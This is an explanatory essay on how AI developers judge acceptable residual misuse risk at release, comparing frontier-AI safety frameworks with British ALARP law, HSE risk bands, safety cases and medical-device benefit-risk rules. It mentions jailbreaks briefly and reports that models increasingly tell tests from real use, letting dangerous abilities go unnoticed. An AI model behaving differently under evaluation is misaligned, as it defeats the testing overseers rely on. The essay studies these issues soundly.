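# Deciding How Much Misuse Risk Is Acceptable When Releasing an AI Model: What Medical Device and ALARP Practice Offer

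## What remains after safeguards, and who has to accept it

Misuse risk is the risk that people will deliberately use an AI model to do harm. It is distinct from the risk of accidents and the risk of a model acting against its developer's wishes. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, monitor how customers use them, and close the accounts of people who abuse them. None of these safeguards works every time, so a developer that releases a capable model accepts the risk that remains, which safety engineers call residual risk.

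Other fields have judged residual risks for decades. Somebody has to decide whether the chance of an implant failing inside a patient, or of a reactor leaking, is low enough to go ahead. The rule for making that decision is called an acceptance criterion. AI developers now make the same kind of decision with much less settled practice to draw on. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), an Oxford-led review of the field, lists as an unsolved problem how to write acceptance criteria that have a meaningful connection to harm.

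### How a frontier model reaches the public

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. They write text and code, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on their own. The process from training to release varies by company. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026 by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, divides that company's process into research, use by employees and release to outsiders. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. Before public release, the company runs further safety tests and studies the alerts from internal use. Outside parties also test its most capable models and their protections against misuse.

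Some tests measure what a model can do, such as whether it has the knowledge or skill to help with a cyberattack. In red-teaming, people or automated systems act as adversaries and look for weaknesses. They often look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to give help its safeguards should block. Both methods can miss problems. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, warn that a red team's failure to find a problem does not show that the risk is low. They add that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release.

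The developer then decides whether to release the model. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of company leaders recommends which safeguards a release needs, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. These details may change, since *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a new version was on the way. Developers sometimes refuse or delay a release. OpenAI, for example, held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet safety standards.

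Regulators of medical products require post-market surveillance, which means systematically collecting evidence of harm from a product in use and acting on it. A company that runs an AI model on its own computers can do something similar after release, because it can monitor the model, tighten its safeguards or withdraw it. The developer of an open-weight model loses those options because anyone can download the model's parameters and run a private copy.

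### Where misuse comes in

Developers' safety policies most often address two dangers, biological weapons and cyberattacks, which are different problems. The biological worry is that a model could help a malicious person with little training do work that used to need an expert. Such attacks are so rare that there is almost no record from which to estimate the risk, and the worst of them could kill enormous numbers of people. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help.

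Cyberattacks happen every day, and AI companies have already found criminals and state-linked groups using their models in these attacks. It is also hard to block attackers without blocking defenders, who ask much the same questions when looking for flaws to repair.

*Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a 2026 survey from the research organisation GovAI, sorts current practice into five kinds: filtering dangerous material out of the training data, training the finished model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its use, restricting who gets access, and testing it before deployment. All of these take resources. Constantin put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 percent, and overhead like that matters to any rule for deciding how much more a company should do.

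### Risk before and after safeguards

In safety work, risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. Inherent risk is the level before any safeguards, and residual risk is the level that remains after them. A model contributes to misuse risk through uplift, which is how much it raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with not having the model.

A simplified calculation shows how these fit together. Let N be the number of people who attempt some kind of attack in a year, p₀ the chance that any one of them succeeds without the model, p₁ the chance with its full help, and L the loss from one success. Uplift is then p₁ − p₀, and the inherent risk that the model adds is

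N × (p₁ − p₀) × L.

If safeguards deny help to a share s of those people, the residual risk is

N × (1 − s) × (p₁ − p₀) × L.

In an invented example, people make 50 attempts a year, and the model raises each attempt's chance of success from 0.1 percent to 0.5 percent. Without safeguards, the model adds 0.2 successful attacks a year, or one every five years. Safeguards that stop 95 percent of the attempts to get help from the model reduce this to one a century. If a jailbreak then circulates online and the safeguards stop only 80 percent, the residual risk quadruples even though the model has not changed.

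The inputs to this calculation are hard to estimate. N depends on how many people want to attempt such misuse, and it may rise if a model makes the attempt look feasible. Multiplying by L also treats one event that kills 10,000 people as equal to 10,000 events that kill one person each. Many regulators reject that equivalence and set separate limits on societal risk, the risk of a single event that kills many people.

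### Absolute and marginal risk

The calculation above compares the new model with a world that has no such model. AI developers call the result absolute risk, meaning the risk that remains after safeguards, without subtracting what other companies' models already make possible. Marginal risk is only what the new model adds to the models and tools people can already get. Suppose, in the same example, that rival products have already raised the attacker's chance from 0.1 to 0.45 percent. The new model then adds 0.05 percentage points instead of 0.4, which means one extra attack every eight centuries instead of one every century.

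There is a decent argument for counting this way, since withholding a model gains the public very little if the attacker simply uses a competitor's. European transport regulators have a comparable rule that a new system may bring no more risk than the existing state of the art. But the state of the art in railways is fairly stable, while the AI baseline moves with every release. Each developer can truthfully report adding a small risk while the total climbs, which Ziosi and colleagues call a "boiling frog" dynamic. They also found no agreement on the baseline. Some developers compare a new model with human performance, others with their own previous model or a competitor's, and the same model can look safe or dangerous depending on the choice.

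### Ways of deciding that a risk is acceptable

Acceptance criteria come in a few main families:

- A numerical limit: the risk is acceptable if its estimated likelihood and severity fall below a figure fixed in advance.
- Reduction as far as practicable: under the British rule that risk be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), a company must keep reducing risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth.
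- Best available technology: the risk is acceptable if the company has used the best safeguards that exist.
- Benefit against risk: someone records a judgment, known as a benefit-risk determination, that the product's benefits outweigh its residual risks.
- Consent: the risk is acceptable if the people exposed to it have agreed to bear it.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes a well-known numerical limit in American aviation, under which failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. ALARP's cost test, called gross disproportion, favours safety because a company may refuse a measure only if the cost far exceeds the safety benefit.

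The criteria can lead to opposite decisions about the same model. A company with the best jailbreak defences in the industry would satisfy a best-technology rule even if determined people still got past them every week. The same model might fail a numerical risk limit, if anyone could estimate the risk. Consent works fairly well for a patient who reads the risks of an operation and signs a form, but nobody can get consent from everyone an engineered disease might reach. Koessler and colleagues point out that the choice of criterion reflects an ethical position, which the people choosing rarely state.

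### The promise made at Seoul

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (October 2023) suggested that AI companies set risk thresholds in advance and reassess the residual risk once safeguards were in place. It offered ALARP as one possible criterion for accepting the risk that remained.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, made a voluntary public promise along these lines. Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and to explain how it chose them. The companies would deploy a model only if they judged that the residual risk would stay below the threshold. If no safeguards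 could achieve that, they would not develop or deploy the model at all. At the same summit, 27 countries agreed to work on shared thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

Most of the thresholds that followed are instead capability thresholds, levels of model ability at which a developer says stronger safeguards are needed. One example is OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced Astra, the first model to reach that level. Given the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. The rating did not bar release, but it meant that OpenAI required stronger safeguards first.

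A capability threshold tells a company when to add safeguards, but not when it has added enough. Monitoring and account checks don't change what a model can do, so the model stays above the threshold however good they become. The company therefore needs a separate criterion for how much residual risk is acceptable. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI will not deploy a model at the "High" level until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". The acceptance decision is the judgment of what counts as sufficient. Bengio and colleagues found that developers' frameworks, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power, typically contain no explicit quantitative limit on risk.

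Developers can reasonably defend setting thresholds based on capabilities instead of stating how much risk they accept. The Seoul text allows this, and testers can measure what a model does far more reliably than anyone can estimate how many people will try to abuse it. Koessler and colleagues also advise companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, but with stated limits on risk behind them. A company that releases a model still accepts some risk even if it never states a figure. In their example, that might be a 0.01 percent increase in the risk that someone acquires a biological weapon.

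Outsiders have had little means of checking a developer's decision to accept the remaining risk. As of February 2026, Bengio and colleagues knew of no established way to validate such a decision before release. In October, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that AI progress had outpaced several of the practices used to manage its risks. It also said that it was not seeking to impose requirements on developers.

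### What any acceptance decision has to settle

Older safety methods rely on workable answers to a few questions, and whether a method can be applied to AI depends largely on whether the same answers are available there. One question is who sets the limit on acceptable risk. A company that earns money from a release has an incentive to find the risk acceptable once the product is ready, so many industries leave the limit to a regulator. Another question is what evidence the decision requires and who gets to examine it.

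It also matters who bears the harm. A patient who risks an implant failing also hopes to benefit from the implant, while the victims of a cyberattack may never have used the model that helped carry it out. It matters just as much whether anyone collects reports of harm after release, who must act on them, and whether the product can still be changed or withdrawn.

The hardest problem with misuse is that attackers adapt to safeguards, whereas the wear on an artificial hip does not depend on how regulators test it. An attacker can read a developer's published safeguards, try a hundred phrasings in an afternoon and share the one that works. By then, the failure rate measured before release may be a poor guide to how often the safeguards fail.

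## ALARP in British safety law

ALARP appears in British law as a duty to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates most British workplaces, treats the two phrases as equivalent. The rule began as a judge's reading of a coal-mining statute. HSE later added numerical limits, at first for nuclear power stations.

### The coal mine case

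The side of an underground roadway gave way and killed a miner named Edwards, and his widow sued the National Coal Board, which ran Britain's mines. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to keep the roof and sides of every such roadway secure. According to CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a legal charity's summary of the case, an owner who failed to do so could escape liability only by proving that preventing the failure had not been reasonably practicable. The Board cited the cost of propping up every roadway in its mines as its defence.

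In the Court of Appeal in 1949, Lord Justice Asquith held that "reasonably practicable" is a narrower term than "physically possible". The owner had to weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble. The owner escaped liability only by showing a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice. The court added that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should carry. The British pipeline operators' association UKOPA still quotes this passage in *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026). The Board had not shown such a disproportion, so the widow won.

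Ordinary cost-benefit analysis asks less of a company, which buys a safety measure only if the benefits exceed the cost.

Parliament used the same phrase in the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which replaced a patchwork of laws for particular industries with general duties towards workers and the public. Breaking those duties is a crime, even if nobody is hurt. *Reasonably practicable*, a textbook chapter on the phrase, explains that the older cases still influence how lawyers understand it, although the Act's general duties give injured people no right to sue.

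### How much risk is tolerable

The Edwards test compares a risk with the cost of reducing it, but it sets no upper limit on risk. A company with a very dangerous process and no affordable way to improve it could pass. HSE dealt with this gap after the public inquiry into Sizewell B, a nuclear power station planned for the Suffolk coast. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry, recommended in 1986 that HSE publish guidelines on the levels of risk that workers and the public should have to tolerate from nuclear power. He thought public opinion should underlie the judgment and that the public had too little information to form one.

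HSE published its answer in 1988 and, after a second inquiry, revised it in 1992 as *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations*. HSE distinguished tolerating a risk from accepting it. People tolerate a risk when they live with it for the sake of some benefit, trust that somebody is controlling it, and expect it to be reduced further where possible. They accept a risk when they are content to take it more or less as it is.

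HSE set the limits by comparing risks that people already faced. It found that a risk of death of about 1 in 1,000 a year was the most that any large group of British workers ordinarily accepted. Only fishermen and some small groups, such as divers and helicopter pilots, faced a higher risk. HSE made 1 in 1,000 the limit for workers and 1 in 10,000 the limit for members of the public, which happened to match the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. At the bottom of the scale, HSE judged that a risk of 1 in a million a year, about the same as the risk of being electrocuted at home, does not change how people behave.

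In 2001 HSE set out the framework for workplace hazards in general in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. It has three bands:

| Band | Yearly risk of death for a worker | Yearly risk of death for a member of the public | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | The activity stops unless the company can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to keep it |
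| Tolerable if ALARP | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million | The company must keep reducing the risk until the next measure would be grossly disproportionate |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million | HSE does not usually ask for more, though the legal duty still applies |

The framework combines several acceptance criteria that other regulators use separately. In the top band, a fixed limit on individual risk protects everyone, whatever the benefits of the activity. Below that band, decisions depend mainly on comparing costs and benefits. Good engineering practice matters at every level.

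HSE calculates these risks for a hypothetical person, such as somebody who lives permanently in the house nearest a plant. This stops an employer from making a dangerous job look safe by replacing workers every few months so that no one is exposed for long.

The figures in the table are HSE guidelines, not law. HSE warned against using them as rigid benchmarks, although industry uses them widely. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, by the risk consultants Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, criticises this practice. The upper limits also rarely affect decisions. By 1999–2000, the yearly death rate in construction was about 1 in 21,000, far below the limit for workers.

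Regulators may still act when the average risk is low. In the late 1990s a member of the public had about a 1 in 1.5 million chance each year of dying from a gas fire, explosion or carbon monoxide poisoning, which put the risk in the broadly acceptable band. HSE still took enforcement action against landlords who skipped cheap safety checks, because their tenants, many of them young, faced a much higher risk than average.

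### Accidents that kill many people at once

Limits on individual risk can fail to account for the full harm of a disaster. Suppose that 10,000 people live around a chemical works, and that an accident killing 50 of them is expected once in 5,000 years. The average resident's yearly risk is 50/10,000 × 1/5,000, or 1 in a million, which is at the edge of the broadly acceptable band. But HSE noted in 1992 that a large accident also destroys property, disrupts a region and raises questions about who was responsible.

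So HSE added a criterion for societal risk. An accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 a year. The invented chemical works is therefore at the limit, even though each resident's risk looks trivial.

The figure comes from Canvey Island on the Thames, where HSE had studied the refineries and chemical stores in the years before the nuclear papers. One major accident there could have caused more than 1,500 casualties. Improvements to the sites brought the estimated chance of such an accident down to about 1 in 5,000 a year. Parliament discussed the reports, and ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. HSE then used the case as a reference point for other industrial sites.

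The criterion covers a single major industrial activity, such as one company's chemical complex or a pipeline. HSE said the criterion might not suit very different dangers, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium, and that it applied particularly where society had some choice about accepting the hazard. HSE had made a related point about nuclear power in 1992, writing that people might reasonably demand a lower risk from something they could decline to build.

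Engineers usually plot societal risk on an FN-curve, a graph of how often accidents kill N or more people. The curve allows a stricter limit on frequency as the number of deaths rises. UKOPA reports that for pipelines, societal risk usually matters more than individual risk in deciding whether a danger is tolerable.

### Good practice first, then cost

A company normally begins its ALARP argument by finding out what competent firms with the same hazard already do, not with a calculation. In *ALARP "at a glance"*, its introduction for new staff, HSE defines good practice as the standards it has recognised as satisfying the law for a particular kind of case. These standards come from regulations, official codes and guidance, standards bodies and trade associations, usually after discussion with employers and unions.

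Where such a standard exists, a company must follow it or show that its own method works at least as well. This applies even when the danger is brief. If good practice calls for a guard on a machine, the guard must be there even when somebody uses the machine for only a minute.

Good practice can fall short of the best that any firm does. If a few firms go beyond the recognised standard, HSE does not require others to follow until it has evaluated the new method and recognised it as good practice. The law also does not require a company to replace every old plant when a safer design appears, but the company should review new options from time to time and adopt those whose cost is not grossly disproportionate.

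The cost comparison becomes important when existing standards don't fully cover the situation, for example with a new technology or an unusual combination of hazards. The company first follows existing practice where it applies. It then lists the further measures it could take, and the presumption is that it will take them. It can decide on many of these by common sense, such as installing a cheap valve that removes a serious danger or rejecting a very expensive change with a marginal effect. HSE expects a formal cost-benefit analysis mainly for the harder cases in high-hazard industries.

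The formal test uses a disproportion factor, which is the number of times the cost may exceed the benefit before the company can refuse the measure:

refuse only if cost ÷ safety benefit > disproportion factor.

HSE has no formula for choosing the factor. Its nuclear inspectors start from figures HSE gave the Sizewell B inquiry: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. UKOPA recommends 10 for pipelines unless a company has already set its own figure.

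HSE also limits which costs the company may count. The company may include installation, training, maintenance and lost production, but not expensive features that add nothing to safety. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, written for inspectors of hazardous installations, explains that the company must subtract any savings, such as lower repair bills, so that the test uses the net sacrifice. If oil stays underground while workers repair a platform, the owner can still extract it later and so may count only the cost of the delay. A company's ability to pay is irrelevant, because otherwise a struggling firm could lawfully run a more dangerous plant than a rich one.

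### The chemical plant example

UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's views, gives the example of a chemical plant where a process could explode, killing 20 people, seriously injuring 40 and slightly injuring 200. Analysts estimate the chance of an explosion at 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant has 25 years left to run. The company wants to know how much it should spend to eliminate the risk.

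The chance of an explosion during the plant's life is about 0.00001 × 25, or 0.00025, which is 1 in 4,000. The checklist values the prevention of a death at £1.25 million, a serious injury at £140,000 and a slight injury at £11,000. The expected benefit of eliminating the explosion is then:

- Deaths: 20 × £1,250,000 × 0.00025 = £6,250
- Serious injuries: 40 × £140,000 × 0.00025 = £1,400
- Slight injuries: 200 × £11,000 × 0.00025 = £550

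The total is £8,200. Because the accident would be so severe, the example uses a factor of 10, which brings the justified spending to about £82,000. The company would have to defend any smaller factor.

£82,000 is a small sum for preventing an explosion that kills 20 people because there is only a 1 in 4,000 chance that the explosion would have happened. A measure that only halved the frequency would justify spending half as much, £41,000. If the true frequency were 1 in 10,000 a year instead of 1 in 100,000, the company would have to spend up to £820,000 to eliminate the risk.

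The answer therefore depends heavily on a number that nobody can observe directly. No plant runs for 100,000 years, so engineers have to estimate it from the failure rates of pumps, valves and people. The checklist warns that some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more, and that a company cannot rely on a result that falls within that margin. Suppose a measure costs £150,000, about 18 times the benefit. That exceeds the permitted factor of 10, but by less than a factor of two, so HSE would not regard it as a convincing reason to refuse the measure unless the company had already used cautious inputs. At £300,000 the company would have a much better argument.

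HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* now puts the cost of a fatal injury at £2,264,000 in 2025 prices, which raises the benefit from preventing the deaths from £6,250 to £11,320. This increase matters much less than a tenfold error in the frequency.

HSE's guidance shows how easy it is to forget the frequency of an accident. Its introduction for staff gives spending £1 million to prevent an explosion capable of killing 150 people as an obvious case of proportionate spending. With the example plant's frequency, lifetime and values, preventing 150 deaths would be worth about £47,000, and even ten times that is less than half of £1 million. The spending is obviously right only if the explosion is much more likely than in the example, or if the size of a possible disaster counts for more than the calculation allows. HSE does give size more weight, and it treats the calculation as one consideration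 among several, never as a complete ALARP argument.

### The safety case

In high-hazard industries, the operator must write a safety case, a document in which it identifies what could go wrong, describes the safeguards and argues from evidence that the remaining risk is ALARP. The operator writes it because the operator knows the plant best and stays responsible for it. The regulator decides whether the argument is good enough.

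Nuclear operators were among the first to work this way. Under the system HSE described in 1992, its inspectors had to be satisfied with a reactor's design before construction could begin. Operators also needed the inspectors' consent to restart a reactor after a shutdown for periodic maintenance. To run an old plant beyond an agreed period, they had to compare it with modern standards and justify any shortfall.

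The safety case became much better known because of a disaster that killed 167 men on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil and gas platform. On 6 July 1988 the night shift started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas escaped and exploded, and pipelines from neighbouring platforms fed the fire. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, concluded in 1990 that detailed rules and inspections had not made the operator examine how the platform as a whole might fail. He recommended that every offshore operator submit a safety case, and that offshore safety move to HSE from the Department of Energy, which also had an interest in oil production. Under regulations made in 1992, an operator could no longer run an installation unless HSE had accepted its safety case.

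A safety case can also be nearly worthless. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a type of patrol aircraft in use for more than 30 years, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the independent review, reported in 2009 that escaped fuel had probably touched a very hot pipe. The aircraft had a recent safety case, which the manufacturer BAE Systems had written for the Ministry of Defence to find dangers of this kind.

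Haddon-Cave found that the people preparing the Nimrod safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for so long, and had treated the work as form-filling. BAE Systems left a large share of the hazards unresolved. The Ministry of Defence accepted the result, and QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported it without examining it properly. The review recommended shorter documents, written with the people who operated the aircraft, and suggested calling them "risk cases" so that nobody would begin by assuming safety.

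The Nimrod case is more worrying than Piper Alpha for anyone who wants to borrow the method. Piper Alpha's operator had never had to make the argument, but the Nimrod's safety case was expensive and had been formally reviewed, and it still gave people false confidence.

### Is the rule too vague?

Companies have some reason to complain that they cannot know in advance what ALARP requires. HSE admits that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on what makes a disproportion gross. It responds that recognised good practice settles most cases, and that a flexible duty lets companies find better methods than a detailed rulebook would allow. That is a good answer for a pipeline or a building site, but a weaker one for a new technology, where the codes do not yet exist and the company has to rely on its own judgment.

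The European Commission objected to the wording for a different reason and took the UK to the European Court of Justice. It argued that a 1989 directive gave employers an absolute duty to ensure workers' safety and that "so far as is reasonably practicable" weakened that duty. In June 2007 the court dismissed the case (C-127/05) because the Commission had not shown that British law fell short of the directive, and it ordered the Commission to pay the UK's costs. The phrase stayed in British law, but the court did not specify how much employers must spend on safety.

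The word "gross" is also less secure in law than HSE's guidance might suggest. *Legislation and proportionality*, an article in the British safety trade magazine SHP, notes that HSE relies on a personal-injury claim, not a criminal case, from 25 years before the 1974 Act. SHP also reports that Lord Mance, in Baker, an appeal under the older Factories Act, regarded the gross disproportion test as an unjustified addition to Parliament's wording. HSE still applies the test, but if courts consistently took Lord Mance's view, a company could refuse a measure once its cost exceeded the benefit by an ordinary margin, and the rule would lose much of its bias towards safety.

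### Does it put a price on lives?

HSE explains that the value of preventing a death describes what people will pay for small reductions in risk. A value of £1 million means that an average person would pay about £10 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death. It is not the worth of any particular person or the amount a court would award for killing one. HSE makes these points in reply to the objection that the chemical plant calculation amounts to letting 20 people die to save £100,000.

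The figure also makes decisions more consistent. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public* argues that wider use of such values would increase spending on safety in some areas and prevent it in others where the benefits do not justify the cost. If officials refuse to choose a figure, their decisions about what to fund within a limited budget still imply one.

This is persuasive when the same people pay for the safety measure and benefit from it, as drivers roughly do with road improvements, but less so when the company saves the money and its neighbours run the risk. HSE's framework partly addresses this problem. No calculation can justify a risk in the unacceptable band, and HSE wrote in 1992 that companies must meet the basic limits even if doing so puts them out of business. The disproportion factor also helps, because it requires a company to value its neighbours' safety at several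 times what the ordinary calculation would. But the neighbours do not choose the factor, and they cannot veto a risk below the upper limit.

### Can a company use it to remove protection?

Suppose the chemical plant already has a system that prevents the explosion and that will cost £200,000 to run for the remaining 25 years. The safety benefit is still £8,200. The company could argue that it may now switch the system off, because the rule would never have required it to spend £200,000. Safety engineers call this argument reverse ALARP.

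HSE rejects most versions of the argument. It judges compliance starting from the company's present situation, including existing safeguards, and aims to improve or at least maintain standards. A company cannot use a cost-benefit analysis to argue against established good practice. If the system is standard for plants of that type, the company has to keep it or replace it with something equally effective.

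HSE allows two exceptions, though. It accepts weaker controls when sound evidence shows that a hazard is much less serious than people had thought, and it lets a company that has voluntarily gone beyond good practice return to the recognised standard. Both are sensible. Without the second, firms would hesitate to add extra controls, because they could never remove them. But the second exception also means that the protection against reverse ALARP is only as strong as the recognised standard, which in a young industry may be low or may not exist.

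### What the rule depends on

Under ALARP, somebody must have the duty to reduce risk. In a mine or a chemical works, this is usually the company that controls the site. It creates the danger, can reduce it and has to pay for doing so. HSE limits the duty to risks that the company can control and that arise from reasonably foreseeable events and behaviour, although it considers less likely events when the consequences would be extreme. A railway operator, for instance, does not have to consider whether higher fares will lead some passengers to travel by car, where they are more likely to die. The operator controls the fare but not the many other things that affect their choice. The more a harm depends on other people's independent decisions, the harder it is to say whose sacrifice should be weighed against the risk.

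The calculation also needs a usable accident frequency. Engineers can estimate one for a valve because thousands of similar valves have failed before, but they have no such record for deliberate attacks. When the likelihood is very uncertain, HSE assumes that the event will happen and concentrates on the consequences. This is cautious, but it removes the low accident frequency that limited the chemical plant's justified spending to £82,000. If the explosion were certain, the same formula would justify spending £328 million, and a company could no longer use it to decide when it had spent enough on safety.

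The company also has to know what further measures it could take, what each would cost and how much risk each would remove. Established industries have catalogues of such measures and long experience of how well they work. Where the benefit of a measure is too uncertain to calculate, UKOPA tells pipeline operators to apply the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty is not a sufficient reason for doing nothing. This works reasonably well for a few doubtful measures, but it gives little help in choosing among dozens when the benefits of all of them are unknown.

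Finally, somebody outside the company must be able to read the argument and reject it. The nuclear inspectorate that HSE described in 1992 could withhold a licence, keep a reactor shut and order changes. Its site inspectors aimed to spend at least a quarter of their time at the plants, and the law largely protected their licensing decisions from interference by government departments and the power companies. They could also see the operator's analyses, so they did not have to trust its risk estimate.

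## Benefit and risk in approving a medical device: the Maestro obesity implant

Medical device regulators, like Britain's nuclear inspectors, can reject a company's safety argument. Under ALARP, a company weighs a risk against the cost of reducing it, but a device maker mainly weighs the risk against the expected benefit to patients. A regulator may therefore accept a fairly dangerous product if the disease is severe enough. AI developers also cite benefits to justify releases, as Anthropic did in its 2026 risk reports.

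### From intended use to the risk management file

Device makers generally manage risk under ISO 14971, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization whose current edition dates from 2019. A manufacturer first defines the intended use, which covers what the device is for, which patients it should help and who will operate it. It also considers "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use that it did not intend but could readily predict from human behavior. This includes a tired nurse's shortcut as well as deliberate misuse.

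In an invented example, a bedside pump gives morphine, and the hazard is an overdose. If a nurse types 50 instead of 5.0, the patient is in a hazardous situation, because the pump is delivering ten times the right dose. Harm follows only if nobody notices in time. The manufacturer can estimate the probability of each step separately. If the typing error happens once in 10,000 uses, and one such error in 20 kills the patient, the chance of death is 1 in 200,000 per use. If hospitals use the pumps a million times a year, that means an average of five deaths a year.

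The manufacturer then compares each risk with acceptance criteria it wrote into its plan beforehand. ISO 14971 contains no figure for acceptable risk. If a risk is too high, the manufacturer considers controls in a fixed order of preference. A safer design comes first, such as a pump that physically cannot run fast enough to give a fatal dose. Protective measures come next, such as an alarm that makes the nurse confirm an unusual dose. Warnings and training come last, because they work only if people follow them. An alarm that caught 90 percent of the errors would cut the expected deaths from five a year to one every two years. The manufacturer must also check whether the control creates a new danger, since nurses learn to ignore an alarm that sounds all day.

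If the residual risk still fails the criterion and no further control is practicable, the manufacturer may carry out a benefit-risk analysis. If the benefits do not outweigh the risk, it has to change the device or narrow the intended use. The manufacturer then judges the overall residual risk, because a pump with forty individually acceptable risks may be unacceptable as a whole. It keeps the records in a risk management file, where a reviewer can trace each hazard from the first analysis to the evidence that the controls work. After sale, it continues to collect information and reopens the analysis when necessary.

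When nobody can estimate the probability of harm, the manufacturer lists the possible consequences and works from those, much as HSE does when a likelihood is very uncertain.

### Why cost is no excuse in Europe

European device law differs from ALARP on whether cost can limit risk reduction. An annex to the 2012 European edition of ISO 14971 warned manufacturers that ALARP involves economic considerations, whereas EU law required them to reduce risks "as far as possible" regardless of cost. The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation keeps the phrase but specifies that reducing risks must not worsen the benefit-risk ratio.

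Suppose a second sensor in the morphine pumps would prevent one death over the life of the product and cost £40 million. That is almost 18 times HSE's current figure for a fatal injury, so a British factory owner facing the same numbers could probably refuse the measure. The European pump maker could not refuse it on grounds of cost, only if the sensor made the pump worse for patients, for instance by needlessly stopping the flow of morphine.

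Read literally, the rule could require manufacturers to spend without limit on tiny improvements. The regulation softens this by having them take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art, and a company can decide not to sell the device. But patients may lose if it does, or if safety features double the price and hospitals buy half as many pumps. A benefit-risk ratio calculated for the patients who do get a pump won't include the second loss. The best defence of the rule is that a company profiting from a device is a poor judge of when safety has become too expensive.

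If the European rule applied to AI, a developer such as OpenAI could not reject monitoring merely because it adds 20 percent to computing costs, but it could object that a stricter filter blocks legitimate work. Suppose a filter halves the remaining misuse risk and reduces the model's value to legitimate users by 5 percent. The benefit-risk ratio nearly doubles, so the company would have to adopt the filter. If a second filter removed only 2 percent of the remaining risk and caused the same loss to users, the ratio would get worse, and the company could refuse it. This test is more definite than gross disproportion, as long as somebody can measure both benefit and risk.

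### What FDA weighs

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may approve a high-risk device only with "reasonable assurance" that it is safe and effective. The agency weighs the probable benefit to health against the probable risk of injury or illness. FDA's *Factors to Consider When Making Benefit-Risk Determinations in Medical Device Premarket Approval* (2019), which updates guidance first issued in 2012, lists the matters its reviewers consider:

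| Factor | What reviewers look at |
|---|---|
| Benefit | Its type, size, probability and duration |
| Harm | Its severity, frequency and duration, including complications of surgery and, for diagnostic tests, wrong results |
| Uncertainty | Weak trial design, missing patients, placebo effects, and whether the results apply to patients outside the trial |
| The disease | How it affects patients and how it progresses |
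| Patients' views | Which benefits patients value and how much risk they would take to get them |
| Alternatives | How well other treatments work and how dangerous they are |
| Mitigation | Whether warnings, training or a narrower use would reduce the risk |
| Later evidence | Whether studies after approval could answer the remaining questions |
| Novelty | Whether a new technology meets an unmet need, in which case FDA may tolerate more uncertainty |

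Reviewers also examine the manufacturer's own decisions about acceptable risk and overall residual risk, such as those ISO 14971 requires. They have no formula for combining the factors. In one real case, an implanted heart monitor reduced patients' time in hospital by about three days, but the operation to implant it required two days in hospital. FDA refused approval because a net reduction of one day did not justify the risks of surgery, and similar devices needed no implant. The agency also warns that it may judge a similar device differently later, once better treatments exist.

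Reviewers record their reasoning on a worksheet of nine questions. A reviewer who cannot yet conclude that the benefits outweigh the risks goes on to consider patients' views and alternatives, then warnings and training, then studies after approval, and finally a narrower use. A "yes" along the way completes the worksheet, so the reviewer has several chances to reach approval but no step for reconsidering an early yes. The order still makes sense in one respect, because the later questions introduce safeguards that FDA can attach to its approval.

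FDA defines an unreasonable risk as one that no set of reasonable patients would accept for the probable benefit. It generally counts only risks supported by valid scientific evidence and leaves out theoretical ones. This rule reasonably keeps speculation from blocking a useful implant, but for AI it could exclude the worst dangers, because the first AI-assisted biological attack might count as theoretical until it happened.

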